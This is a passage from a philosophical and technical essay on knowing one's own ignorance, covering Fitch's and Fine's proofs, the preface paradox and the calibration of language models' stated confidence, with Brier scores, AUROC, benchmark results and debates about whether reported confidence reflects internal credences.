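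The name refers to Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary who spoke in 2002 of "unknown unknowns". The Plain English Campaign gave him an award for the most nonsensical remark by a public figure, but *We don’t know we don’t know* (Carrara, Chiffi and colleagues, 2019) defends the remark as a sensible classification.

Nobody can know that they are Rumsfeld ignorant of a particular p. Someone who knew this would know both that they were ignorant whether p (Ip) and that they did not know they were ignorant (¬KIp). Knowing the first means KIp. Since knowledge is factive, the second would also be true, which contradicts KIp. This is Fitch's argument with Ip in place of p, and it also needs only distribution and factivity.

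The result about second-order ignorance needs a stronger logic called S4. In S4, anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, which philosophers call positive introspection. Like most such logics, S4 also assumes that people know whatever follows logically from what they know. Fine's proof then has three steps:

1. Second-order ignorance implies ignorance. Suppose a person is not ignorant whether p because she knows p. By positive introspection she knows that she knows it, so she knows that she is not ignorant whether p, and she is not second-order ignorant. The same reasoning applies if she knows ¬p.
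2. Second-order ignorance therefore implies Rumsfeld ignorance, because it includes not knowing that one is ignorant.
3. If she knew that she was second-order ignorant whether p, she would know that she was Rumsfeld ignorant of p, which is impossible.

In S4, therefore, a person can stand in only three relations to a question. She knows the answer, she knows that she does not know it, or she is ignorant at every level, a condition Fine calls a "black hole". The ignorance extends to every level because not knowing about her second-order ignorance is itself third-order ignorance, and so on.

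Positive introspection is controversial, and Fine shows that without it a person could know of her own second-order ignorance. Fan (2026), in *Fitchean Ignorance and First-order Ignorance*, reports that some researchers object to Fine's result that, in S4, every higher level of ignorance reduces to the second, and develops more general logics without this reduction. For language models, positive introspection is a particularly strong assumption. Kadavath and colleagues had to train models to predict whether they knew an answer, and a model that can produce an answer may still fail to predict that it can.

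### Knowing that there is a gap

Knowing that some such truth exists is compatible with Fitch's argument. Suppose a reliable checker tells a proofreader that exactly one of a page's twenty lines is wrong, but not which, and she cannot rule out any of them. Whichever line it is, it is wrong and she does not know that it is. She therefore knows that there is a line of which both things are true, though she does not know this of any particular line. Step 2 of Fitch's argument does not apply here, because it splits a conjunction that somebody knows, and she knows no such conjunction about any particular line.

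The short proof about Rumsfeld ignorance also concerns a single p, so it does not cover the general claim. However, Fine proves a further theorem in S4 that does. Nobody can know that they are second-order ignorant about at least one item on a finite list. Suppose the list has two lines, the proofreader knows that she is second-order ignorant about at least one of them, and it is in fact line 1. Then, for all she knows, she already knows whether line 1 is right. If she did, she would know that she was not second-order ignorant about line 1, and she would still know that she was second-order ignorant about one of the two. She would therefore know that she was second-order ignorant about line 2, which the earlier theorem rules out. The same reasoning shortens a longer list by one line at a time.

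This separates two similar-sounding admissions. A person can know that a page contains an error she has not identified. But in S4 she cannot know that it contains an error she does not know she is ignorant of, which is the strict meaning of "unknown unknown". That result depends on positive introspection, the assumption that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it.

Neither admission needs to be knowledge, though, and none of these theorems limits how confident a person can be. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the holder of ticket 512 can be 99.9% confident that it will lose, but most philosophers would say that she does not know it will. She can then be just as confident in the conjunction "ticket 512 will lose and I do not know that it will". This has the form p ∧ ¬Kp, so Fitch's argument shows that she cannot know it. A model can likewise write "There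 may be something here that I am missing" without claiming to know that there is.

Carrara and colleagues go further and argue that people can justifiably assert even the kinds of ignorance that they cannot know. In the logic of *We Don't Know We Don't Know*, an assertion is justified if there is a proof of its content, even if no actual person ever knows the proof. The asserter is idealised and distinct from the inquirer whose knowledge is in question, so there can be a proof that line 12 is wrong and that the model does not know it. The paper calls the case where the asserter and the inquirer are the same "puzzling" and assumes it does not arise. The argument therefore supports a proofreader's remark about the model's ignorance better than the model's own remark about it.

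In one of the paper's examples from science, researchers tried to explain smell with the strategies that had worked for vision, hearing and touch, but these failed. The neuroscientist Stuart Firestein concluded that the brain must use some other strategy for smell, and that nobody has any idea what it looks like. He still specified what was unknown and ruled out several possible answers. Scientists also know about this gap, so it is not an example of the kind of ignorance that Fine proved nobody can know they have.

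### A hundred answers

In *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965), David Makinson imagined an author who believes every statement in his book but writes in the preface that it is bound to contain mistakes. Each belief seems reasonable, yet they cannot all be true.

Suppose a model in the author's position gives 100 answers, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the chance of at least one error is about 99.4%. The expected number of errors is 100 × 0.05 = 5. It is consistent to be 95% confident of each answer and 99.4% confident that at least one is wrong. The paradox arises only if high confidence counts as outright belief and the author has to believe everything that his beliefs jointly imply.

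"Some of these are wrong" can clearly be true or false here. It is false if all 100 answers are right, and a reader can check them. But it gives almost no new information to a reader who already knows how accurate the model is. Information theorists measure information in bits, and a message carries more bits the less likely its content was beforehand. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. For this reader, "some of these are wrong" carries less than a hundredth of a bit, while "answer 37 is wrong" carries more than four bits.

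"About five are wrong" still does not identify any particular mistake, but it is much more informative than "some are wrong" to someone who has no idea how reliable the model is. If he thought every number of errors from 0 to 100 was equally likely, "some are wrong" would exclude only zero, while "about five", taken to mean two to eight, would exclude 94 of the 101 possibilities. He can also check it. If the stated accuracy is correct, the count will fall between two and eight about 90% of the time and reach fifteen less than once in 5,000 trials. Twenty errors would therefore be strong evidence that the model had overstated its accuracy, but they would be consistent with "some are wrong".

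These figures depend on the answers being independent. If all 100 were right or wrong together, depending on one assumption with a 95% chance of being right, the expected number of errors would still be five. But the chance of any error would fall to 5%, and "about five are wrong" would always be false, because the number of errors could only be 0 or 100.

Real errors can come in clusters. OpenAI withdrew three of the mathematical manuscripts the day after it released them, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. The company also revised 14 others for problems ranging from proofs to citations.

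### What a stated domain adds

An admission of ignorance that cannot be tested may still be true or false. Rescher mentions that nobody knows what Caesar had for breakfast on the Ides of March, yet "Caesar had figs that morning" is either true or false, even if every trace of the meal is gone. "There is something here that I do not see" meets even the requirement A. J. Ayer defended in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), that a factual statement is meaningful only if some observation would bear on it, because finding an error would bear on the admission.

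If a claim that an error exists states its domain, failing to find an error there also counts as evidence. "There is an invalid step in this proof" concerns a finite number of steps, so a reader can refute it by checking every step and finding them all valid. A computer can do this for some of OpenAI's manuscripts, because their proofs are also written in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. The domain has to specify the kind of fault as well as the place, because a proof that passes this check can still have a fault of another kind. Mint notes that mathematicians must still assess the proof's assumptions and significance.

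OpenAI, rather than the model, warned that some of the results without a Lean version could contain issues. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results have one, so the warning covered the other 58%. It didn't indicate how many errors to expect there, and the word "could" weakened it further. Sutherland made a more definite forecast. He expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

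"I understand more than I can show" also becomes testable if the speaker says what "show" means. Suppose a model claims to understand more of a proof than it can write out. An examiner could offer it four possible next steps, only one of them valid, and ask it to choose. If it chooses well on many such questions but cannot write the steps, it has some ability that its written proof did not display. Similarly, in Polanyi's example, a person shows that he knows a face by picking it out of a crowd. The claim is untestable only if "show" covers any possible evidence.

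Whether an admission of ignorance is trivial depends on what the hearer already believes and on when the model makes it. A reader who thinks each of the model's answers has a 99.99% chance of being right expects only about a 1% chance of any error in 100 answers, so "some of these are wrong" gives her more than six bits of information. If the model adds the same warning to every page, a fault that experimenters can measure, she has no reason to reread one page before another. If it adds the warning to one page in ten, and those pages do contain more overlooked errors, she can use the same warning to decide where to start, because the other pages lack it.

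Context usually answers the charge that such statements are incomplete. When a user pastes in a page and asks whether it is ready to print, "something here" means a fault on that page that matters for printing. The charge succeeds when there is no such context, as when a model opens a new conversation with "There is something that I do not see." A defender could reply that "something" ranges over everything there is. That would make the sentence complete, but also trivial, since it would be true of anyone who is not omniscient. The same reply would not complete "I understand more than I can show", because a reader would still not know what counts as showing.

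### Ignorance of what one has no concepts for

Some ignorance is more fundamental than overlooking an error. Rescher's example is that Caesar could not have known that his sword contained tungsten. Caesar was intelligent enough, but nobody in his time had the concept of tungsten. He therefore could not have asked whether his sword contained any, so he could not have used Rescher's own solution either.

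Under Fine's definitions, Caesar was ignorant of whether the sword contained tungsten, since he knew neither that it did nor that it did not. But the definitions don't distinguish him, who had never heard of tungsten, from a metallurgist who has not yet run the test. Economists have found this difference hard to represent. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) that, given some plausible assumptions about unawareness, the usual models of knowledge cannot describe a person who knows some things and is unaware of others.

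Caesar could still have made a general admission. "My sword may contain substances that nobody has thought of" uses only concepts that he had, and it concerns a particular object. Without "may", the claim is true or false, and the tungsten in Rescher's example makes it true. Nobody in Caesar's time could have confirmed or refuted it, but a modern metallurgist could confirm it. Caesar's best evidence would have been that earlier generations had also lacked concepts that later proved necessary.

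Rescher contrasts the unknown with the blank squares of a crossword, which the solver can count before filling them in. Boston's 1995 telephone directory is also a closed field, because everything that can be known about its contents is printed in it. The natural sciences are not closed, and Rescher concludes that nobody can sensibly estimate how much in them remains unknown. That is too sweeping as a claim about all ignorance, since statisticians do estimate the size of some unseen sets from samples. It is more persuasive where nobody has the concepts to describe the set's members.

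A stated domain such as "in this proof" identifies the steps a reader has to check for errors, but not the ideas that might be missing, because an idea that would make the proof half as long may not appear anywhere on the page. After checking every step, a mathematician can withdraw "There is a mistake here that I have not found", but she may have just as much reason as before to say "There is something here that I do not grasp."

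A specialist may have good evidence for a general admission of ignorance. Rescher holds that a weaker mind cannot understand how a stronger one works. As van Woudenberg explains Rescher's view, the weaker mind can still recognise that the stronger one solves problems the weaker one cannot. If the proof checker Lean accepts a proof and the specialist still cannot see why the theorem is true, she has evidence that there is a correct argument she does not understand.

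However, the writing may be at fault. Infobae reports that one mathematician could not understand the manuscript on a favourite problem, and that another, Roland Bauerschmidt, dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish. A better exposition would help to show whether the first mathematician lacked a concept or the manuscript was badly written. The writing was at fault if she can then follow the proof with the concepts she already had. If she first has to learn a new concept, she lacked that concept, although she could not have named it beforehand.

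Lean's acceptance is evidence that the proof is correct, but the model that wrote the proof cannot use that evidence to claim that it understands more than it can show. Lean would accept the same proof even if the model had found the steps without understanding why they work.

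## The view that reports of uncertainty can be scored like forecasts

When an AI system answers "1931, though I am only about 70% sure", a checker can look up the date. She can also collect hundreds of such reports and count how many of the answers are right. Meteorologists have long judged forecasts this way. One day's weather cannot prove or refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. But if rain falls on only 40 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gives that figure, her forecasts are bad, even though none of them was false.

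The case for measurement is that a set of reports can be wrong even if no single report in it is true or false. Suppose a model writes "90%" after each of 100 answers on unrelated subjects and gets 60 right. If every answer had a 90% chance of being right, the expected number would be 90, with a standard deviation of 3, so 60 is ten standard deviations too low. This mismatch remains on any account of what "probably" means or what "I" refers to.

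A model could also pass this test without having intentions, interests or credences, since even a printed table that listed kinds of question with an accurate success rate for each could pass. A sceptic may call that a weakness, because a good score does not show that the model examined its own internal states. But the table would still be useful to a user who only wants to know whether to rely on the date of the bridge.

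### Three ways to obtain a number

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models a template with fields for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. This method works with any model that writes text, including commercial ones whose makers do not reveal output probabilities. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose it for that reason, but they concede that the scores may partly reflect how a model follows instructions and how the prompt frames the request.

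Another method is to ask a model the same question repeatedly, as researchers do to measure intrinsic uncertainty. If 14 of 20 answers name 1931, the experimenter records a confidence of 0.7 in that date. Han and colleagues estimate that this would take 100 times the computing power on difficult reasoning questions. The recorded confidence can also be too low if a question has several right answers. A model that can list primes may name a different one each time someone asks for a prime below 208, so its answers will rarely agree although all of them are right.

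The third method is to read the probabilities from which the model samples its answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that these are probabilities of particular wordings, so if a model can phrase a claim in many ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even when the claim is nearly certain. Kadavath and colleagues avoid this by giving the model its own proposed answer and measuring the probability it assigns to "True", which they call P(True). That probability is not split among the different ways of wording the answer.

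The three methods can give different numbers for the same answer, so a finding about one of them need not hold for the others.

### Turning hedges into numbers

Scoring a report of uncertainty requires a number, but people mostly hedge in words. Lin and colleagues gave the model five words for its confidence, assigned each a band of probability 0.2 wide, and scored each word as the midpoint of its band, so "medium" counted as 0.5. Meaningless names for the five levels worked slightly better than words like "lowest". The ordinary meaning of the words therefore contributed nothing in that experiment, and the model had learned the scale as a code.

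Users have not learned what probability each expression of uncertainty is meant to convey, so researchers also need to know how people interpret them. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable Sonia thought rain was, in steps of five from 0 to 100. They tested 14 expressions and used statements that participants could not check, so that participants' own opinions would not affect their answers. Individuals can differ considerably, but the most common answers rose steadily from the weakest expressions to the strongest.

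Seven of the ten language models tested interpreted expressions of uncertainty much as people do. However, the models' interpretations depended far more than people's on whether the statement was true. When ChatGPT wrote headlines for two similarly structured passages that each called a finding "probable", it wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity drives climate change, but described only a "possible link" between vaccination and autism. If a researcher uses one model to convert another's hedges into numbers, the converter may therefore assign "probably" a higher probability when the answer is right, which would make the hedges look better than they were.

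### Three scores

Each answer has a confidence p between 0 and 1 and a result y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers usually use these to compute one or more of three scores over the N answers.

- Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The experimenter sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. In symbols, ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average p in bin b − average y in bin b|, where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Zero is perfect.
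- The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared distance between confidence and result: (1/N) × Σ (p − y)². Zero is perfect, and anyone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.
- AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means that the confidence is no guide at all.

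Calibration error depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to its answers on 50 questions and gets 35 right, and assigns 30% on another 50 and gets 25 right. With a separate bin for each confidence level, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.2 in both bins, so the calibration error is 0.2. With one bin for all 100 questions, average confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so the overconfidence on the first set cancels the underconfidence on the second and the error is zero.

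The Brier score needs no bins, and it is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her actual credence. Suppose her credence in an answer is q and she reports r. With probability q, by her own lights, the answer is right and she loses (1 − r)². Otherwise she loses r². Her expected loss is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her choice of r affects only the first term, which is smallest when r equals q. If her credence is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.21, reporting 0.9 gives 0.25, and reporting 1 gives 0.30.

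Squaring the distance matters because a loss equal to the plain distance between report and result would reward exaggeration. The same forecaster would then expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 by claiming certainty. Calibration error is not a proper scoring rule either, as Lin and colleagues note of the version they used, since a model can reduce it to zero by always stating its overall accuracy.

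Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, a forecaster who has credences and wants a good score does best by reporting them honestly. But a low Brier score does not prove that the reports were honest, and a model that is only taking a test neither gains nor loses anything from its score.

### Three models and a hundred questions

Three invented models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 60 right. They differ only in the confidence they state.

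| | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% on all 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 90% on 50, 30% on 50 | 45 and 15 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Model C | 90% on all 100 | 60 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Model B's 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones form 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 45 × 35 = 1,575 of these pairs, the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one 30%. In another 750, the two confidences are equal, and each tie counts as half, which adds 375. Model B's AUROC is therefore 1,950 / 2,400, or about 0.81.

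Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help an editor decide which answers to check. If she has time to check 50 of the 100, she has to pick at random and finds about 20 of the 40 errors. With Model B, she checks the answers marked 30% and finds 35 errors.

Model C's stated confidence is Model A's plus 30 percentage points. The excess raises its Brier score by 0.3² = 0.09, from 0.24 to 0.33. Anyone who knows how accurate Model C is on questions of this kind can subtract the 30 points, but the result is only as good as Model A. Rescaling can't make either model match Model B, because their confidence levels don't indicate which answers are more likely to be wrong.

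### The founding experiments

Early results were discouraging. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested whether the output probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated on question answering. They found that the probabilities clearly were not, although fine-tuning and later corrections could help.

Lin and colleagues then tried to teach the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to write down its confidence. They used 21 kinds of arithmetic task, which they split into subtasks by features such as the number of digits. For each subtask they took 100 questions, recorded GPT-3's answers, and labelled every answer with GPT-3's success rate on that subtask. This gave them about 10,000 training examples, all addition or subtraction. Arithmetic was a good choice because GPT-3's strengths and weaknesses at it differ so much from people's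 that copying human expressions of confidence would not have produced the right figures.

The more important test used different kinds of question from those in the training set. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime, the confidence that the fine-tuned model wrote had a Brier score of 0.220. This was better than the 0.374 for GPT-3's probability for its own answer and the 0.341 for a constant figure, chosen because it scored best on the training set. On harder multiplication and division, though, the written confidence scored 0.155, no better than the constant's 0.153, and the answer's probability did best with 0.104. The experiment showed that a model could learn to write informative confidence figures, but it gave much weaker support to the idea that such figures stay accurate when the questions change.

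*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* extended the work to models of up to 52 billion parameters and many more subjects. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' output probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. But when the team replaced the last option with "none of the above", calibration and accuracy both fell, because the largest model tended not to choose that option even when it was correct.

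The models had more difficulty judging their own answers. Without worked examples, P(True) stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples in the prompt, it became reasonably well calibrated. On short-answer questions, it improved further when the prompt also included several other answers the model had produced to the same question. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than its answers overall.

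The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict the share that were correct, which they called P(IK), the probability that "I know". On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. Adding relevant text to the prompt also changed the predictions. P(IK) was 18% for an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, and it rose to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although they had trained the model on questions alone.

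On LAMBADA, a story-completion task, the same trivia-trained model gave low probabilities almost everywhere. Its AUROC worsened to 0.606 and its Brier score to 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. When the researchers included LAMBADA and other tasks in the training, its AUROC on LAMBADA recovered to 0.853 and its Brier score to 0.108.

### How current models score

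The most quoted figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard gives each model's accuracy and a calibration error based on its stated confidence. This version of calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps weigh more. When the exam came out in early 2025, the models tested typically had calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%.

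By late 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard answered 54.8% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 39%. The next two had almost the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors were 20% and 51%, so higher accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduced part of the table in May 2026, identifies the model with the 51% error as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and lists errors of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 47% for Claude Opus 4.7.

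The error in a model's stated confidence can fall without the model becoming a better judge of its answers. Han and colleagues measured an error of 34% for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, compared with 83% for its predecessor, o1. When they replaced o3's stated confidence in each answer with a random number between 0 and 100, the error was 36%. On a test where a model gets only a fifth of the questions right, stating lower confidence is enough to improve the score. Han and colleagues saw no clear tendency for o3's higher-confidence answers to be right more often.

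Mistakes in the exam also account for some of the measured error. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a version with corrected questions and answers, on which Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 56% to 49%. On the corrected items alone, the error fell from 74% to 45% while accuracy rose from 19% to 49%, because the model had been confident and right where the answer key was wrong. The overall calibration error of 49% is still very large, and bad answer keys do not explain most of it.

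ffrench-Constant and colleagues found better results with 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. These covered spatial puzzles, precise calculation, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores of the 15 models, both 0.103. Someone who guessed at random and always said 25% would average 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

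One volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, against the volunteer's 70.5%. If each had given their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored about 0.14 and the volunteer about 0.21. The volunteer's confidence therefore improved on that baseline by much more than Gemini's did. One person is weak evidence for a comparison between people and machines, but the example shows how much a Brier score can depend on knowing the answers.

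In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's probabilities implied that it would resolve about 54 of these, but it resolved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have received for giving every problem a 50% chance.

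Yet the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave 75% or more (24%), and five of the other 70 (7%). The percentages would have given a mathematician some help in deciding which problems to try first, but believing them would have wasted a great deal of effort. The exact AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes and some problems were solved by the same methods. But it is consistent with Yona and colleagues' finding that in published studies of factual questions AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85, a range in which many wrong answers still get higher confidence than right ones.

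In some newer tests, models resemble the invented Model C. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports an audit in which GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence between 90 and 100, while Claude Fable 5's figures varied more. The models in the audit were right far less often than their stated confidence implied.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a test in which six models judged an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher on the wrong answers. The task is narrow, but for some of these models, anyone who sent the low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have been sending the more accurate ones.

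### Calibrated over which questions?

If a model's confidence is too high on one test and too low on another, a critic can reasonably ask what "well calibrated" means. Philosophers call the general difficulty the reference-class problem. John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), where he noted that any single case belongs to many classes and that the frequencies in them differ. The question about the old bridge is about a date, a bridge, local history and a small town. The answers the model marks "70%" might be right 70% of the time overall, but 90% of the time for famous bridges and 40% of the time for obscure ones. The "70%" on 1931 would then be accurate for the model's "70%" answers as a whole but much too high for those about obscure bridges.

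o3 was overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam, with an average confidence of 55% and an accuracy of 20%. Han and colleagues found it underconfident on GSM8K, a set of easy mathematics problems, where it got 97% right but its average confidence was 84%. Adding a request to explain its confidence to the prompt cut the calibration error on GSM8K from 24% to 9% without improving the answers, even though o3 did not supply the explanations. A calibration figure therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and questions. Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained predictions, for example, failed on story completion.

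Lin and colleagues built a reference class into their training by labelling each answer with GPT-3's success rate on questions of the same type. They acknowledge that a correct "10 × 10 = 100" could therefore be labelled with low confidence, because GPT-3 usually failed at multiplying two-digit numbers. That label would be absurd for such an easy sum, even though it would accurately reflect GPT-3's success rate on that type of question.

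A defender of measurement can accept that calibration is relative to a set of questions and still hold that it is a matter of fact. A thermometer may be accurate between 0 and 40 degrees and useless at 200, so its maker states the range. Testers can likewise name the question set, and they can require more than a good average. *Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson et al., 2018) defines one such requirement, that forecasts be calibrated within each of a large collection of groups as well as overall. If a model met this requirement for famous and obscure bridges separately, that would resolve Venn's difficulty for that distinction, though not for every distinction someone might draw later.

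Some classes of answers are unfair tests of calibration. If a tester takes Model B's 50 answers marked 90% and keeps only the five that were wrong, even a perfectly calibrated model will look severely overconfident, because the tester used the results to choose the answers. Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster who learns each result before making the next forecast must expect to be calibrated, in the long run, over any series of forecasts selected using only information the forecaster had at the time. This suggests that testers should count poor calibration over a class against a model if the model could have recognised the class beforehand, but not if they assembled the class from the model's mistakes.

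According to Scale Labs, Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. Only 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter. High calibration errors were therefore almost guaranteed for the models used in the filtering. Later models weren't involved, but they may share many of the same blind spots, and nothing in the answer template indicates that the questions were selected because earlier models failed them. A person who knew this would lower her confidence. The exam's calibration errors are good evidence of how models behave on questions that look answerable but usually aren't, and poor evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

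The conjectures have a similar bias, although in this case the model chose them. A list of problems that the model gives at least a 50% chance of being solved will include many whose chances it has overestimated and omit those whose chances it has underestimated. Khaitan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how the model behaves below 50%. But a mathematician who asks a model which problems to attempt will get this kind of list, so for her this is the right class of problems to score the model on.

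### What a good record shows about one report

The other objection is that calibration is a property of a set of reports, so it cannot show that any single report is right. A user who asks one question about a bridge gets only "1931" and "70%", and she did not ask how the model performs on other people's questions.

Suppose a system says it is 70% confident that a bridge opened in 1931. The squared error of its report is 0.09 if the bridge opened that year and 0.49 if it did not, but neither number shows whether 70% was the right confidence to report. A single answer can settle that only at the extremes, since one mistake refutes a report of 100%.

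But if the objection means that the record is irrelevant to the single case, it would also rule out the accepted use of medical tests. A doctor who reads one blood test relies on how the test has performed on thousands of other patients. That record is evidence about the next result as long as the next case resembles the earlier ones and the doctor knows nothing that sets it apart. Similarly, a user should ignore the model's 70% if she has the 1931 newspaper in her hand, and should trust the 70% less if she knows only that the town is small and that the model does badly on small towns.

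Models A and B present a more serious problem. On the same question, Model A gives a probability of 60% and Model B gives 90%, and both are perfectly calibrated. If calibration made individual reports correct, the answer would have two correct probabilities. Model B's figure is more useful because B sorts its answers by how likely they are to be right and A does not, but a third model might sort them more finely still and give 97%. A model's record can show that its figures are reliable and how informative they are, but not which figure was correct for 1931.

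If anything makes a single "70%" correct, it might be agreement with the state of the model that wrote it, which is called faithfulness. A printed table of success rates would pass every test of calibration, but it has no such state for its numbers to agree with.

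## Whether the report reflects a state inside the model

Unlike a printed table, a language model may have some degree of confidence that the bridge opened in 1931. If it does, "I am 70% sure" can match or misstate that confidence, whatever the true date is. To check whether it matches, someone has to show that the model has such a confidence and measure it without relying only on the model's own statements.

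### What researchers claim about a model's confidence

Researchers often write sentences such as "The model is 70% confident that the bridge opened in 1931." Keeling and Street argue that such sentences can be true or false and that the credences they mention plausibly exist. They also argue that the usual ways of measuring credences may not track them, so the sentences could be generally false even if models have credences.

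Here, "truth-apt" (able to be true or false) describes the researcher's sentence, not the model's. In the same way, a vet's statement that a dog is in pain is true or false even though the dog states nothing.

Keeling and Street argue for the claim about truth-aptness by ruling out other things the researchers might mean by "confidence". One is the probability of the next token, but the researchers also attribute to models confidence about film directors and historical dates. Another is a useful number that engineers can extract from a model, with no state behind it. Keeling and Street reply that this doesn't fit the researchers' stated aim of building honest models. Some researchers also warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, and this warning would be pointless if they only wanted a calibrated number.

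If models have no credences, every such attribution rests on a false presupposition. Keeling and Street count the attributions as false, but other philosophers would not. P. F. Strawson argued in *On Referring* (1950) that when someone says "The present king of France is bald", the question of whether this is true or false does not arise, because there is no such king. On that view, "My confidence in 1931 is 70%" would be neither true nor false if the model had no confidence at all. The sceptic could therefore accept that a model's words have their ordinary meaning and still deny that some of its reports are true or false.

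Keeling and Street set a demanding standard for whether a model has credences. They take a credence to be a mental state that, together with preferences, causes behaviour, and they assume that a model's credences would be the same kind of state as a person's. Economists often use the word in a weaker sense, for a number that a theorist works out from an agent's consistent choices and that has no causal role.

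A model's own reports are poor evidence of a state inside the model, because a system trained to mimic human language would produce them even without one. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, provide better evidence. They can predict better than chance whether a statement the model is processing is true. But the activity could carry that information without being a belief. Keeling and Street point out that a probe would succeed just as well if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth.

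### How the settings change the measurement

Even if models have credences, a single answer of "70" may not reflect one, because the program picks the written figure at random from several that the model might have produced. Keeling and Street conclude that a written figure cannot directly indicate a credence. Their objection is weaker when the same question is asked many times. If most of 100 replies fall between 93% and 97%, it is reasonable to infer a credence near 95%, as it would be for a person whose estimates vary slightly.

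Another problem with counting repeated answers to the question itself is that the count depends on the experimenter's settings. Suppose the model gives "1931" a probability of 0.7 and "1928" a probability of 0.3, and treat each year as a single token. At temperature 1, about 70 answers in 100 will be 1931, and at lower temperatures more will be. Many programs also use top-p sampling, which samples only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, that set contains only "1931", so all 100 answers will be 1931. The model's weights are the same in every case, so if they encode a credence, these counts cannot all measure it.

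Keeling and Street suggest that the experimenter use the temperature used in training, typically 1, and let the program draw from every token. The counts then approach the probabilities that the model learned. This removes the distortion, but they still see no positive reason to think that those probabilities reflect the model's credence.

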